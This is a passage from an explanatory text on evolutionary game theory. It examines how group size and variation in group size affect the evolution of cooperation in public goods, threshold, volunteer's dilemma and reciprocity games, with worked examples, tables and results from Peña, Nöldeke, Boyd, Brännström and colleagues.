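At a rest point of the larger group, *g*ₙ₊₁ is zero, so *g*ₙ has the opposite sign to the slope. If the rest point is stable, the slope is negative, so cooperation is still advantageous in the smaller group at that share, and the smaller group's stable rest point must be higher. If the rest point is unstable, the slope is positive, so cooperation is not yet advantageous in the smaller group, and its unstable rest point must also be higher. Peña and Nöldeke used this argument to prove that every mixed rest point moves down as groups grow, as long as the number of rest points stays the same.

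A lower stable rest point means that fewer individuals cooperate. A lower hurdle helps cooperation because it enlarges the basin of attraction of the more cooperative outcome, which is the range of starting shares of cooperators that lead to it. The volunteer's dilemma has only a stable rest point, so increasing group size can only reduce the share of cooperators.

When a good has increasing returns, by contrast, a larger group can only help cooperation. Suppose that the first contribution adds 0.4 to everyone's benefit, the second 0.8, the third 1.2 and so on, and that each contribution costs 1. Cooperators do better than defectors once individuals have more than 1.5 cooperating co-players on average, so the share of cooperators in the population must exceed 1.5/(*n* − 1). This threshold falls from 0.75 in groups of three to 0.30 in groups of six and 0.15 in groups of eleven. Above it, everyone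 eventually cooperates, whatever the group size.

Both effects appear together in a threshold game, in which everyone receives the benefit if at least a fixed number of members cooperate. One of Peña and Nöldeke's examples has a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and a threshold of three cooperators.

| *n* | Hurdle | Stable share | Average cooperators per group | Chance that the group reaches the threshold |
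|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.68 |

In groups of thirty, cooperation takes hold once 4 per cent of the population cooperate, compared with 24 per cent in groups of five. But after it has taken hold, almost a third of groups of thirty fail to provide the good.

Peña and Nöldeke connect the two effects to animal behaviour. When one watchful animal is enough to warn the others, each has less reason to keep watch in a larger group, and field studies often find that individual vigilance falls with group size. Bark beetles, by contrast, need large numbers to overcome a tree's defences. In such cases, each participant's effort is more likely to succeed in a larger group.

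### When cooperation disappears altogether

The result about falling rest points holds only if the rest points still exist in the larger group. Peña and Nöldeke illustrate how this condition can fail with a cost of 1, a benefit of 2.8 and a threshold of four cooperators. A contribution secures the benefit only if it is pivotal, meaning that exactly three co-players cooperate. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting only if the chance of being pivotal exceeds 1/2.8, or about 0.36.

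In groups of five, this chance reaches at most 0.42, when three quarters of the population cooperate. The gain function is positive around that share, so the population has an unstable rest point at 0.61 and a stable one at 0.86. In groups of six, the chance never rises above 0.35, so both rest points vanish and cooperation dies out from any starting share below 1. Peña and Nöldeke proved that increasing group size can remove mixed rest points only in even numbers and can never create new ones.

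With a threshold of four, the highest possible chance of being pivotal keeps falling as groups grow but levels off near 0.22. A benefit above about 4.5 times the cost therefore preserves the cooperative outcome at every group size.

Shrinking a group towards its threshold also makes each member's contribution more likely to be pivotal. In groups of four, a contribution is certain to be pivotal if everyone else cooperates, and universal cooperation is stable once the share of cooperators exceeds 0.71. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* uses the same reasoning to argue that enlarging a group around a fixed threshold does not help cooperation, because each contribution becomes less likely to be pivotal. This holds even though cooperation also does well at low thresholds and the fixed threshold becomes smaller relative to the group.

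When the benefit is divided among the members, each one's portion shrinks as the group grows, so the stable share falls by more than it does without division. The hurdle can move either way, because a larger group makes it easier to find enough partners but gives each of them less. Peña and Nöldeke compare groups of four and five with a threshold of three and a cost of 1. If the benefit to be divided is 20, the larger group lowers the hurdle from 0.31 to 0.29 and the stable share from 0.92 to 0.71. If it is 14, the hurdle rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and the stable share falls from 0.88 to 0.58. Cooperation disappears when the group size reaches seven in the first case and six in the second.

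All these results describe a very large population in which selection alone decides the outcome. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, analysed a finite population of *N* individuals in which payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom. Chance can then carry the population past any rest point. The multiplication factor may depend in any way on the number of contributors, but cooperators are the more common type in the long run if

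*r* when all *n* members contribute > *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*)

Averaged over all possible shares of cooperators, a cooperator and a defector are equally likely to be in a group with any given number of contributors from one to *n* − 1. They receive the same return in such a group, so the returns in partly cooperative groups cancel out of the condition. Only a cooperator can be in a group where everyone contributes. In a population of 100, the condition requires a factor above 2.02 in pairs, 5.2 in groups of five and 11 in groups of ten, so it becomes harder to meet as groups grow. These thresholds exceed *n* because of the reduction factor that Zhang and colleagues found for small populations.

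A threshold good worth 5 to each member at a cost of 1 has a factor of 5 at full contribution, wherever the threshold lies. By this measure, it favours cooperators in groups of up to four. In a very large population, however, the volunteer's dilemma with the same payoffs settles at a cooperator share of only 0.42 in groups of four. The results differ because a rest point is where strong selection holds the population, whereas Wang and colleagues' condition averages over all the shares that a drifting population passes through.

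### Reciprocity in larger groups

People who meet repeatedly can make their cooperation depend on what others did before. This works well between two players. A reciprocator cooperates first and then copies its partner, so a defector can exploit it only once. In 1988 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson examined whether reciprocity also works in larger groups. They concluded that "reciprocity is likely to evolve only when reciprocating groups are quite small", which the blog post *The role of reciprocity* (2012) quotes and disputes. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, put the limit at about ten members unless relatedness is very high.

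Because a group member cannot withhold a public good from one free rider, it can respond only by stopping its own contributions, which also hurts everyone who cooperated. Reciprocators in these models therefore follow a threshold rule, cooperating in the first round and continuing as long as enough members cooperated in the previous round.

Suppose that reciprocators keep cooperating only if all their co-players do, that the pool is multiplied by 1.5, and that a group plays 21 rounds. In the first round, a reciprocator earns 1 − 1.5/*n* less than a defector would in its place. It recovers this loss only if all its co-players are reciprocators too, in which case it gains 0.5 in each of the remaining 20 rounds. If groups form at random and reciprocators make up a share *p* of the population, the chance of such a group is *p*ⁿ⁻¹. Reciprocators therefore spread only if *p* exceeds 2.5 per cent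 in pairs, 51 per cent in groups of five, 76 per cent in groups of ten and 88 per cent in groups of twenty.

A more tolerant rule lets cooperation survive in groups with a few defectors, but those defectors then benefit from the good in every round. Tolerance is also limited because, when the members divide a pool, a cooperator profits from a round only if the group has more than *n*/*r* cooperators. If *r* is constant, this threshold grows with group size.

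This explains why the share of strict reciprocators needed for cooperation to get started rises with group size, while Peña and Nöldeke's theorem implies that it should fall. The theorem assumes that the payoffs from a given number of cooperators stay the same as the group grows. Dugatkin's (1990) model of reciprocity among fish that inspect a predator together meets that assumption, and he found that larger groups needed a smaller share of cooperators to get started. So whether larger groups help or hinder reciprocators depends on whether the number they need is fixed or grows with the group.

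New reciprocators also have difficulty spreading because they are rare and, when groups form at random, almost never share a group. If group members tend to share ancestors, however, some will carry the same inherited strategy. In a pair, even a small chance of this can be enough for reciprocity to spread, because a long run of mutual cooperation brings large benefits. In a large group, several members must share the strategy for this to happen.

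Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, returned to this question with a more realistic model of human ancestral populations. Foraging bands form at random within larger ethnolinguistic groups, which exchange few migrants. Relatedness varies between ethnolinguistic groups, so a rare strategy is concentrated in a few of them. In the 1988 model, every pair of individuals had the same independent chance of sharing a rare strategy.

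This clustering matters most in large bands. With a relatedness of 0.07, near the upper end of the genetic estimates for foragers, their formula gives a 15 per cent chance that a rare reciprocator's band of ten contains at least three reciprocators, counting itself. The chance would be 13 per cent if each co-member had an independent 7 per cent chance of being a reciprocator. For at least ten reciprocators in a band of forty, the chances are 5.5 per cent with clustering and about 0.1 per cent without it. Boyd and colleagues concluded that the earlier work had overestimated the relatedness that contingent cooperation needs.

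Their results are still unfavourable to large groups. In bands of ten, reciprocators who need three cooperators can spread even at fairly low relatedness if the group interacts more than about a hundred times. Boyd and colleagues consider that many interactions plausible for sharing food but less so for warfare. In bands of forty, reciprocators who need ten cooperators spread under plausible conditions only if relatedness is near the top of the estimated range. Those who need 80 per cent of the band to cooperate would have to interact an enormous number of times. The strategies that spread most easily also remain a minority, because defectors do well once enough groups sustain cooperation. Boyd and colleagues therefore think punishing defectors better explains widespread cooperation, since a minority of punishers may be enough to make everyone else contribute.

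These models make reciprocity an all-or-nothing response. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replaced it with a graded one, in which individuals adjust their contribution to the average that others gave. In a talk of the same name, Takezawa reported that this one change significantly alters the 1988 result. With a graded rule, a single defector does not make everyone else stop contributing at once. In a group of ten with one defector, if the other nine each match the average that others gave, their contributions shrink by only a ninth in each round.

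The same weak response also delays the reward for cooperating. Suppose everyone matches the average of the others' last contributions, and one player gives a single extra unit. Each co-player gives 1/(*n* − 1) more in the next round, and these increases prompt smaller ones in later rounds. With a multiplication factor of 1.5, the player recovers the extra unit after one further round in a pair, 4 in a group of five, 9 in a group of ten and 20 in a group of twenty. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, also stress that the response to an individual's past behaviour weakens rapidly with group size, so reciprocity alone cannot sustain cooperation in very large groups.

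*The role of reciprocity* objects that people in large groups mostly reciprocate in pairs, with friends and colleagues whose history they know, and that these overlapping relationships can spread cooperation through the whole group. This describes much everyday help fairly well, but it does not solve the problem for a shared good unless people use their private relationships to reward those who contribute to it.

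### Partial free riders and pivotal cooperators

In laboratory games, many participants match what others give. About one in ten match the others' average only until it reaches about half of the maximum, and then give less the more the others give. If the others give 70 per cent of what they have, such a person gives 30 per cent. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, studied whether evolution could favour this hump-shaped response.

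They simulated populations of 250 groups, with 3 to 16 members each, over 50,000 generations. Individuals could be hump players, conditional cooperators, who match the others' average at every level, unconditional cooperators, who give everything, or defectors, who give nothing. Group members adjusted to one another until their contributions settled. Individuals then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring formed new groups at random. Every population began with defectors only, so cooperation could arise only through mutation.

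The benefit was non-rival, like the light from a lighthouse. If everyone contributed the maximum, each member received 0.4 times *n*, so full cooperation was worth more in larger groups. At lower contributions, the benefit followed an S-shaped curve that rose fastest when the group's average contribution was half the maximum. Otsubo and colleagues varied the curve from almost straight to almost a step.

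At one fairly steep setting, conditional cooperators made up about 96 per cent of the population in groups of four, and cooperation was high. In groups of twelve, hump players made up about 56 per cent and unconditional cooperators about 23 per cent, and the average contribution was about 56 per cent of the maximum. In groups of sixteen, defectors were the most common type at about 49 per cent, unconditional cooperators had almost vanished, and the average contribution was about 5 per cent.

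Hump players take advantage of generous partners, but they can help cooperation survive in larger groups. When Otsubo and colleagues reran the same simulations without the hump strategy, defectors took over in groups of nine or more. With hump players present, the mixture of hump players and unconditional cooperators persisted in groups of eight to thirteen. Hump players slightly reduced cooperation only in small groups, where conditional cooperators could sustain it by themselves.

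The explanation is that an unconditional cooperator can be pivotal. Suppose the group receives the whole benefit once its average contribution passes one half, and nothing before then. A group of only hump players never passes this threshold, because no hump player gives more than half. If an unconditional cooperator replaces one of them, the others match the higher average until it passes one half, then reduce their contributions slightly. In a group of twelve, the hump players settle at about 0.48 each, and the group's average is 0.52. The unconditional cooperator pays the full cost of 1, but every member receives 4.8, whereas without that contribution the group would receive nothing.

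Unconditional cooperators can therefore invade a population of hump players. As they become more common, more groups contain two or more of them, and the second one adds a cost without changing the outcome. Hump players then do better, since they bear about half the cost for the same benefit. By Otsubo and colleagues' formulas, the two strategies do equally well in groups of twelve when about 82 per cent of the population are hump players. About one group in ten then has no unconditional cooperator and receives no benefit.

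Otsubo and colleagues found that unconditional cooperators can coexist with hump players in groups of any size from three, but with defectors only in groups of eleven or more. A single cooperator among defectors is never pivotal, so cooperation cannot start in a population of defectors. Once cooperation is established, a contribution decides the outcome only if about half of the co-players cooperate. In groups of nine, the chance of this is at most 0.27 and the benefit is 3.6, so the expected benefit is slightly less than the cost of 1. In groups of eleven, the chance is at most 0.25 and the benefit is 4.4, so the expected benefit just exceeds the cost. This again shows that a benefit that grows with group size can outweigh a falling chance of being pivotal.

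Defectors cannot easily enter the mixture of cooperators and hump players, because a defector lowers the benefit in some groups where a hump player would not. If a group of hump players contains one unconditional cooperator and one defector, the hump players and the group's average both settle at exactly one half, which brings only half of the benefit. In groups of twelve, a defector in the balanced mixture saves about 0.44 compared with a hump player but loses about 0.66 in benefit from such groups.

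The analysis of pairs of strategies predicts a stable mixture at sizes where the simulations showed collapse. This is probably partly because the simulated populations start with only defectors, among whom hump players give almost nothing. The finite steepness probably also contributes, because the benefit does not jump suddenly. One unconditional cooperator raises the average to 0.52 in a group of twelve and 0.515 in a group of sixteen, so the extra benefit can be smaller than the cost.

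The mechanism also depends on where hump players begin to hold back. Otsubo and colleagues found that if hump players do so before the group has contributed enough to produce the benefit, the strategy is no longer advantageous and can undermine cooperation. The researchers do not know whether people who play this way adjust their turning point to the good in question.

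## Groups of unequal size: the mathematics

Animals and people rarely live in groups of a single size, but the models so far give every group the same *n*. Wolf packs, fish shoals and human gatherings, for example, often include many small groups and a few very large ones. Replacing these groups with one average group can give wrong results, because most individuals belong to groups that are larger than average, and because the average effect of several group sizes often differs from the effect of the average size.

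Suppose half the groups in a population have 2 members and half have 8. The mean group size *K* is 5, but the groups of 8 hold four times as many individuals as the pairs. So 80 per cent of individuals are in groups of 8, and the average individual's group has 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 members. Statisticians call this way of counting size-biased sampling. Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, call the size of the group that a random individual finds itself in the experienced group size. If *q*ₙ is the fraction of groups that have *n* members, then

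share of individuals in groups of size *n* = *n* × *q*ₙ / *K*

average experienced group size = *K* + (variance of group size) / *K*

In the example the variance is 9, so the average individual is in a group of 5 + 9/5 = 6.8. The gap between this figure and the mean group size can be much larger. If group sizes start at one and each size is 20 per cent rarer than the size below it, the mean is still 5, but the average individual is in a group of 9.

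The models in this section take the distribution of group sizes as given, although in nature it may depend on how individuals disperse and survive. They also assume that individuals join groups at random, so cooperators and free riders experience the same mix of sizes.

### Only the mean matters in the linear game

Take the linear game with *r* = 3.5 and the same mix of pairs and groups of 8. An investor's MPCR is 3.5/2 = 1.75 in a pair and 3.5/8 = 0.4375 in a group of 8. Averaged over individuals, it is

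0.2 × 1.75 + 0.8 × 0.4375 = 0.70

which is exactly 3.5/5, the MPCR in a population where every group has 5 members. Free riders therefore win in both populations. If individuals were equally likely to be in a group of either size, the average would be 1.09 and investment would pay.

The match with 3.5/5 is no accident. In a group of *n*, each member would get back *r*/*n* from a unit of its own, so these returns add up to *r* over the whole group, whatever its size. With *K* individuals per group on average, the return per individual is *r*/*K*. In symbols,

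average MPCR = sum over *n* of (*n* × *q*ₙ / *K*) × (*r* / *n*) = *r* / *K*

Individuals are more likely to find themselves in large groups, in proportion to group size *n*, but this cancels out because the pool is also divided by *n*. Peña (2011), in *Group-size diversity in public goods games*, derived this result for the replicator dynamic and concluded that variation in group size can't by itself sustain cooperation in the linear game. Models in which variation does seem to help also include something else, such as a network or a mean group size that changes over time and sometimes drops below *r*.

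The *K* in this rule is an average over groups. Asking individuals how large their groups are and averaging the answers gives 6.8 in the example. With *r* = 6, that figure would give a return of 0.88 and lead us to predict free riding, but the correct return is 1.2, so investment spreads.

The rule also assumes that an individual invests the same amount in any group. If individuals could adjust to group size, with *r* = 3.5 they would invest in pairs and free ride in groups of 8. The rule further assumes that reproduction is linear in payoff, so that a gain in one group offsets an equal loss in another. Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation in population evolution*, simulated a linear game with groups of 1 to 5 members in which reproduction is not linear in payoff. In their model, the chance that a newborn cooperates follows an S-shaped curve in the difference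 between the total payoffs of cooperators and defectors in one group, and a noise level sets the steepness of the curve. With a mean size of 3 and *r* = 3.5, the rule predicts full cooperation from any starting point, but at low noise some of their populations reached full cooperation while others, from different starting points, settled into a lasting mixture.

The same cancellation applies if the multiplication factor depends on group size. The average return is then the mean factor over all groups divided by *K*, so it does not matter which groups have the high factors. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, studied size-dependent factors on random networks where each player had six neighbours on average. They let the factor rise with group size up to 11 members and held its average over groups constant. This increased cooperation.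 When only the largest groups came close to the full factor, cooperators survived at an average factor little more than half of what they needed when every group had the same one. Random mixing predicts no improvement, so it must come from the network and from the way players copied their neighbours. With a uniform factor, small groups on these networks cooperated more than large ones, but when the factor rose with size, large groups cooperated more.

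### Curved benefits and Jensen's inequality

When the benefit function is curved, the mean group size is no longer enough to predict the level of cooperation. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer provides the whole benefit. If volunteering costs 1 and each member receives 5, the stable share of volunteers in groups of 5 is 0.33. If individuals were equally likely to be in a pair or a group of 8, the share would be about 0.60. But if pairs and groups of 8 are equally common, an individual is four times as likely to be in a group of 8, and the share is about 0.31.

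A volunteer makes a difference only if nobody else in the group volunteers. When the share of volunteers is 0.33, the chance of this is 0.20 in a group of 5, exactly the value at which volunteering breaks even. It is 0.67 in a pair and 0.06 in a group of 8. The average of these two is 0.36, almost twice the value in a group of 5, because the chance falls steeply as the first few members join and then flattens out.

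Jensen's inequality, which Johan Jensen published in 1906, is the general form of this result. If a function is convex, so that its graph bends upwards, the average of its values is at least as large as its value at the average. The inequality is reversed for a concave function, whose graph bends downwards, and the two quantities are equal for a straight line.

With size-biased odds, the chance of being the only potential volunteer is 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.18, which is slightly too low for volunteering to be worthwhile, so the share of volunteers falls slightly to 0.31. The larger group that the average individual experiences lowers the share, while the variation in group size raises it. If groups were nearly equal in size, with a mix of sixes and sevens in which the average individual's group had 6.8 members, the stable share would be 0.24. A mix of twos and eights with the same average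 for individuals raises it to 0.31.

At the stable share, nearly half of the pairs have no volunteer, compared with one in twenty groups of 8. Members of pairs earn 2.3 on average, and members of groups of 8 earn 4.4. The population average is 4, the same as when every group has 5 members.

Which effect wins depends on the size of the benefit. The table gives the stable share of volunteers at a cost of 1.

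| Benefit to each member | All groups have 5 members | Half the groups have 2, half have 8 | Half the individuals are in groups of 2, half in groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The last column describes a population with four pairs for every group of 8. Its mean group size is only 3.2, but its average experienced size is 5, the same as in the first column. Compared with the first column, variation in group size helps cooperation in every row. In the middle column, the mean group size is 5, and variation helps only when the benefit is large.

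Peña explained this pattern using Jensen's inequality. Because an individual's odds of being in a group of *n* are proportional to *n*, the function to average over groups is *n* times the gain from cooperating in a group of that size. Variation in group size promotes cooperation where this product is convex in *n* and inhibits it where the product is concave. To a first approximation, the effect is proportional to the product's curvature and to the variance-to-mean ratio of group size.

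In the volunteer's dilemma the product is concave in small groups and convex in large ones, and the group size at which it changes gets smaller as volunteers become more common. Variation therefore tends to help when volunteers are already common, which happens when the cost of volunteering is low relative to the benefit. Peña estimated that variation starts to help when the cost-to-benefit ratio falls below about e^(−2(*K* − 1)/*K*), or 0.20 for a mean size of 5. The middle row of the table has almost exactly this ratio. A mix of groups of four and six leaves the share of volunteers at 0.33, and only the much wider spread of groups of two and eight changes it noticeably.

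Peña compared groups of constant size with three increasingly spread-out distributions of group size, the last with a long tail of very large groups. Sizes ranged from 2 to 100, with a mean of 5. The more the sizes varied, the further the result moved from the constant case, and the gains at low costs were larger than the losses at high costs.

Peña also analysed a game with no turning point, in which each further cooperator adds *w* times as much to the pool as the one before and the members divide the total equally. Returns diminish if *w* is below 1 and increase if it is above 1. In this game, variation in group size always helps cooperators. With a cost of 1, a first contribution worth 15 and *w* = 0.5, the stable share of cooperators is 0.48 in groups of 5 and 0.74 in the mix of groups of 2 and 8. With a first contribution worth 1.5 and *w* = 1.5, cooperation takes over only if the share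 of cooperators starts above a threshold, which the same mix lowers from 0.70 to 0.54.

The result differs because the benefit is divided, as in the linear game. Large groups count for more in an average over individuals because they have more members, but each member gets a proportionally smaller share, so the two factors of *n* cancel. This leaves an average that weights all groups equally, and the only remaining effect is the upward one from Jensen's inequality.

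### When variation helps and when it hurts

Peña and Nöldeke turned these cases into general rules for goods that every member enjoys in full. They work with the sequence of gains from switching, *d*₀, *d*₁, *d*₂, .... The sequence is convex if each change from one term to the next is at least as large as the change before it, counting a decrease as negative.

According to their first rule, if the average experienced size stays constant, more variation in experienced size promotes cooperation when the sequence is convex and inhibits it when the sequence is concave. The volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 5 has the sequence 4, −1, −1, −1, …, which is convex because it drops once and then stays level. This is why the last column of the table is always higher than the first.

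The second rule holds the average over groups constant, so more variation also raises the average experienced size. That rise helps cooperators if the gains increase with the number of other cooperators and hurts them if the gains decrease. Variation in group size therefore reliably promotes cooperation only when the sequence of gains is convex and increasing, and reliably inhibits it only when the sequence is concave and decreasing. The volunteer's dilemma has a convex but decreasing sequence, so it meets neither condition. In one of Peña and Nöldeke's examples, with a cost of 2.5 and a benefit of 12, more variable sizes lower the share of volunteers when the average over groups is held at 5 and raise it when the average experienced size is held at 5.

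We can isolate the effect of experienced size with the previous section's game with increasing returns, where the first contribution adds 0.4 to everyone's benefit, the second 0.8 and so on. Because the gains rise in equal steps, variation in experienced size has no effect if the average stays the same. Cooperators still need to meet more than 1.5 other cooperators on average. This requires a cooperator share of 0.38 in groups of 5 but only 0.26 in the mix of groups of 2 and 8, because the average individual there has 5.8 co-players instead of 4.

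For many goods neither rule applies. With a threshold of three cooperators, the gain from switching to cooperation is positive when exactly two co-players cooperate and negative otherwise, so the gain sequence is neither convex nor concave. Peña and Nöldeke list this game, reciprocity in groups and the volunteer's dilemma with shared costs as cases that need a separate calculation for each distribution of group sizes. For example, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a change from groups of 5 to the mix of twos and eights lets cooperation spread once the share of cooperators exceeds 0.18 rather than 0.24, but it lowers the stable share from 0.76 to 0.41. The pairs can never provide the good, because that takes three cooperators.

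The variance alone does not determine the outcome either. Peña and Nöldeke compared two populations playing a volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 6 and a cost of 1. In the first, individuals experience groups of 2, 4 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In the second, they experience groups of 3, 4 and 7 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both distributions have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.4, but the stable share of volunteers is 0.57 in the first population and 0.51 in the second. Their rules therefore use a stricter definition, under which one distribution is more variable than another if the average of every convex function of group size is at least as large. This holds if the two distributions have the same mean and the more variable one puts more weight on both very small and very large groups and less on those in between.

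### Continuous investment

When investment is continuous, variation in group size can affect both the level of investment a population reaches and whether the population stays uniform at that level. Brännström, Gross and colleagues (2010) analysed both questions with adaptive dynamics in *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation*. In the games they studied most closely, an individual's payoff *P* depends on its own investment and its group's average investment, but not directly on the number of members. The linear game is one example, since each player receives *r* times the group's average investment, minus its own investment.

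Suppose that residents invest *X* and a rare mutant invests *x*. Nearly all of the mutant's co-players are residents, so in a group of *n* the average investment is (*x* + (*n* − 1)*X*)/*n*. The mutant's initial growth rate, or invasion fitness, is its advantage over a resident averaged over the group sizes it may experience:

invasion fitness = sum over *n* of (*n* × *q*ₙ / *K*) × [*P*(*x*, (*x* + (*n* − 1)*X*)/*n*) − *P*(*X*, *X*)]

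Write *P*₁ for the rate at which the payoff changes with an individual's own investment, which is usually negative because investing is costly, and *P*₂ for the rate at which it changes with the group's average. A mutant that invests one unit more raises the average in its group by 1/*n*, so in groups of size *n* its advantage changes at the rate *P*₁ + *P*₂/*n*. Averaging this with the size-biased weights cancels the *n* once more and leaves

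direction of selection = *P*₁ + *P*₂ / *K*

Investment stops evolving where this is zero. Theorists call such a level a singular investment, and its value depends on the distribution of group sizes only through *K*.

The result does not extend to payoffs that depend directly on group size. For such payoffs, Brännström and colleagues applied Jensen's inequality to *n* times the strength of selection in a group of *n*. If this product is convex in *n*, variation in group size strengthens selection for investment. If it is concave, variation weakens selection, sometimes enough to eliminate cooperation. All three outcomes can occur with the square-root benefit used earlier for groups of fixed size, with each unit of investment again costing 1.

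| What each member receives | Stable investment, all groups of 5 | Stable investment, half the groups of 2 and half of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × √(total investment) | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 4 × √(average investment) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 × √(total investment), divided by *n* | 0.032 | 0.045 |

In the first row, everyone benefits from the whole good, and variation in group size reduces investment because most individuals are in large groups, where others already contribute plenty. In the last row, the members divide the good, and the high returns in pairs outweigh the low returns in groups of 8.

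### How a population splits into investors and free riders

Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, showed that a population in which everyone invests alike can evolve into one where large investors live alongside individuals who invest very little. They studied pairs, in which both partners benefit from the total investment and each bears the cost of its own. Hauert (2004), in *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, worked through the case in which benefit and cost are both quadratic. Suppose a total investment of *s* brings each partner a benefit of 6*s* − 1.4*s*², and investing *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, costs 4.56*x* − 1.6*x*². Each further unit of investment then adds less benefit than the one before, but also costs less.

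From any starting point, this population evolves towards an investment of 0.6, where everyone earns 3.02. A rare mutant that invests nothing then earns 3.10 and one that invests 1 earns 3.06, so both can spread. The population reaches 0.6 and then branches because a change by the whole population affects the marginal benefit more than a change by one individual. If everyone invests one unit more, the total in each pair rises by two, so the marginal benefit falls by 5.6 while the marginal cost falls by 3.2. Investing more then lowers an individual's payoff, and selection pushes the population back. If a single mutant invests one unit more, the total rises by only one. The marginal benefit then falls by 2.8, less than the 3.2 fall in marginal cost, so the mutant gains by investing still more. For the same reason, a mutant that invests less gains by reducing its investment further.

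Hauert reports that in the quadratic case the two branches move apart until they reach the limits of the range. In this example, 59 per cent of individuals end up investing 1 and 41 per cent invest nothing. Both types earn 2.69, less than the 3.02 that everyone earned before the split, although the average investment has hardly changed. With other curves, the upper branch can settle below the maximum. In *Evolutionary Dynamics*, Hauert calls such a split in human societies the "Tragedy of the Commune", because unequal contributions to a communal enterprise can offend people's sense of fairness and lead to conflict.

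Since group size in nature varies, and fluctuating environments often help different types to coexist, one might expect variation to make such splits more common. Brännström and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. Their test of whether a population branches uses the curvature of the payoff at the singular investment. *P*₁₁ is the curvature with respect to an individual's own investment, *P*₂₂ the curvature with respect to the group's average, and *P*₁₂ measures how one's own investment alters the value of a higher average. *H* is the average of 1/*n* over all groups. A population evolves towards the singular investment if

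*K* × *P*₁₁ + (1 + *K*) × *P*₁₂ + *P*₂₂ < 0

and it branches there if, in addition,

*K* × *P*₁₁ + 2 × *P*₁₂ + *H* × *P*₂₂ > 0

*H* appears only in the condition for branching. A mutant that deviates by one unit shifts its group's average by 1/*n*, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of that shift, 1/*n*². The size-biased weight cancels one factor of *n*, which leaves the average of 1/*n*. This average is smallest when all groups have the same size and approaches 1 when most groups have a single member and a few are very large.

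Brännström and colleagues applied the test to the game above by letting the benefit depend on twice the group's average investment, which in a pair is the total. The second derivatives are then *P*₁₁ = 3.2, *P*₂₂ = −11.2 and *P*₁₂ = 0, and *K* is 2. The first condition gives 6.4 − 11.2 = −4.8, so the population approaches 0.6 however group sizes vary around a mean of 2. In fixed pairs, *H* is 1/2 and the second condition gives 6.4 − 5.6 = 0.8, so the population branches. In an even mix of groups of 1 and groups of 3, *H* is 2/3 and the second condition gives 6.4 − 7.47 = −1.07, so the population does not branch. They confirmed both outcomes in simulations of individuals.

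The payoffs of rare mutants show why. In the even mix, a quarter of individuals are alone and three quarters are in groups of 3.

| Investment | In a pair | Alone | In a group of 3 | Average over the mix of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.10 | 0 | 3.90 | 2.93 |
| 0.6 (residents) | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 3.06 | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.98 |

A free rider does very well in a group of 3 but gets nothing when alone. A full investor gains when alone, but too little to make up for its losses in groups of 3. If the population also contained pairs, group size would vary less, but the population would still stay uniform as long as groups of 1 and groups of 3 each made up more than about 21 per cent of all groups.

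Brännström and colleagues proved that enough variation in group size always prevents branching when the payoff is a benefit minus a cost. With this payoff, *P*₁₂ is zero, so as *H* approaches 1, the condition for branching approaches *K* × *P*₁₁ + *P*₂₂ > 0, the reverse of the condition for reaching the singular investment.

### Slime moulds and multiplicative payoffs

The result can reverse when benefit and cost are multiplied together. Starving cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, from one or several strains, gather into a fruiting body. Some cells form a stalk, and the others become spores that disperse from the top. A strain's success is roughly the quality of the stalk times the share of its own cells that become spores. In this model each strain counts as one player, so a fruiting body from a single strain is a group of one.

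When all groups are the same size, a payoff that is a product can be treated as a sum, because taking logarithms does not change which strain does better. This does not work when group sizes vary, because a strain's success is then its average payoff over those sizes, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Brännström and Dieckmann showed in 2005 that evolutionary branching occurs in their slime mould model only if the number of strains varies.

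A simple version of such a payoff is e^(10*m*) × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of its cells a strain puts into the stalk and *m* is the average share in the fruiting body. If the mean number of strains is 5, the singular investment is 0.5. The table compares the payoffs of mutants with those of residents, which are set to 1, in a population where every fruiting body contains five strains and in one where half contain one strain and half contain nine.

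| Share put into the stalk | Always five strains | Alone | With eight other strains | Average over the mix of 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 (residents) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 2.17 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

Both mutants do worse than the residents in groups of five, but better in the mix of group sizes. The generous strain more than doubles its payoff in the one case in ten when it builds the stalk alone, and the stingy strain gains in the other nine. For this payoff, branching requires *H* to exceed 2/*K*, which can't happen if all groups are the same size, because *H* is then 1/*K*.

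For the slime mould, Brännström and colleagues give *P*₁₁ = 0, *P*₁₂ = −0.14 and *P*₂₂ = 0.79, with a mean of 7.5 strains per fruiting body. The first condition gives −0.40, so the population reaches the singular investment. The second gives −0.28 + 0.79 × *H*, which is −0.17 when strain number barely varies and becomes positive once *H* passes 0.35. A population with equal numbers of 1-strain and 14-strain fruiting bodies has an *H* of 0.54 and would branch.

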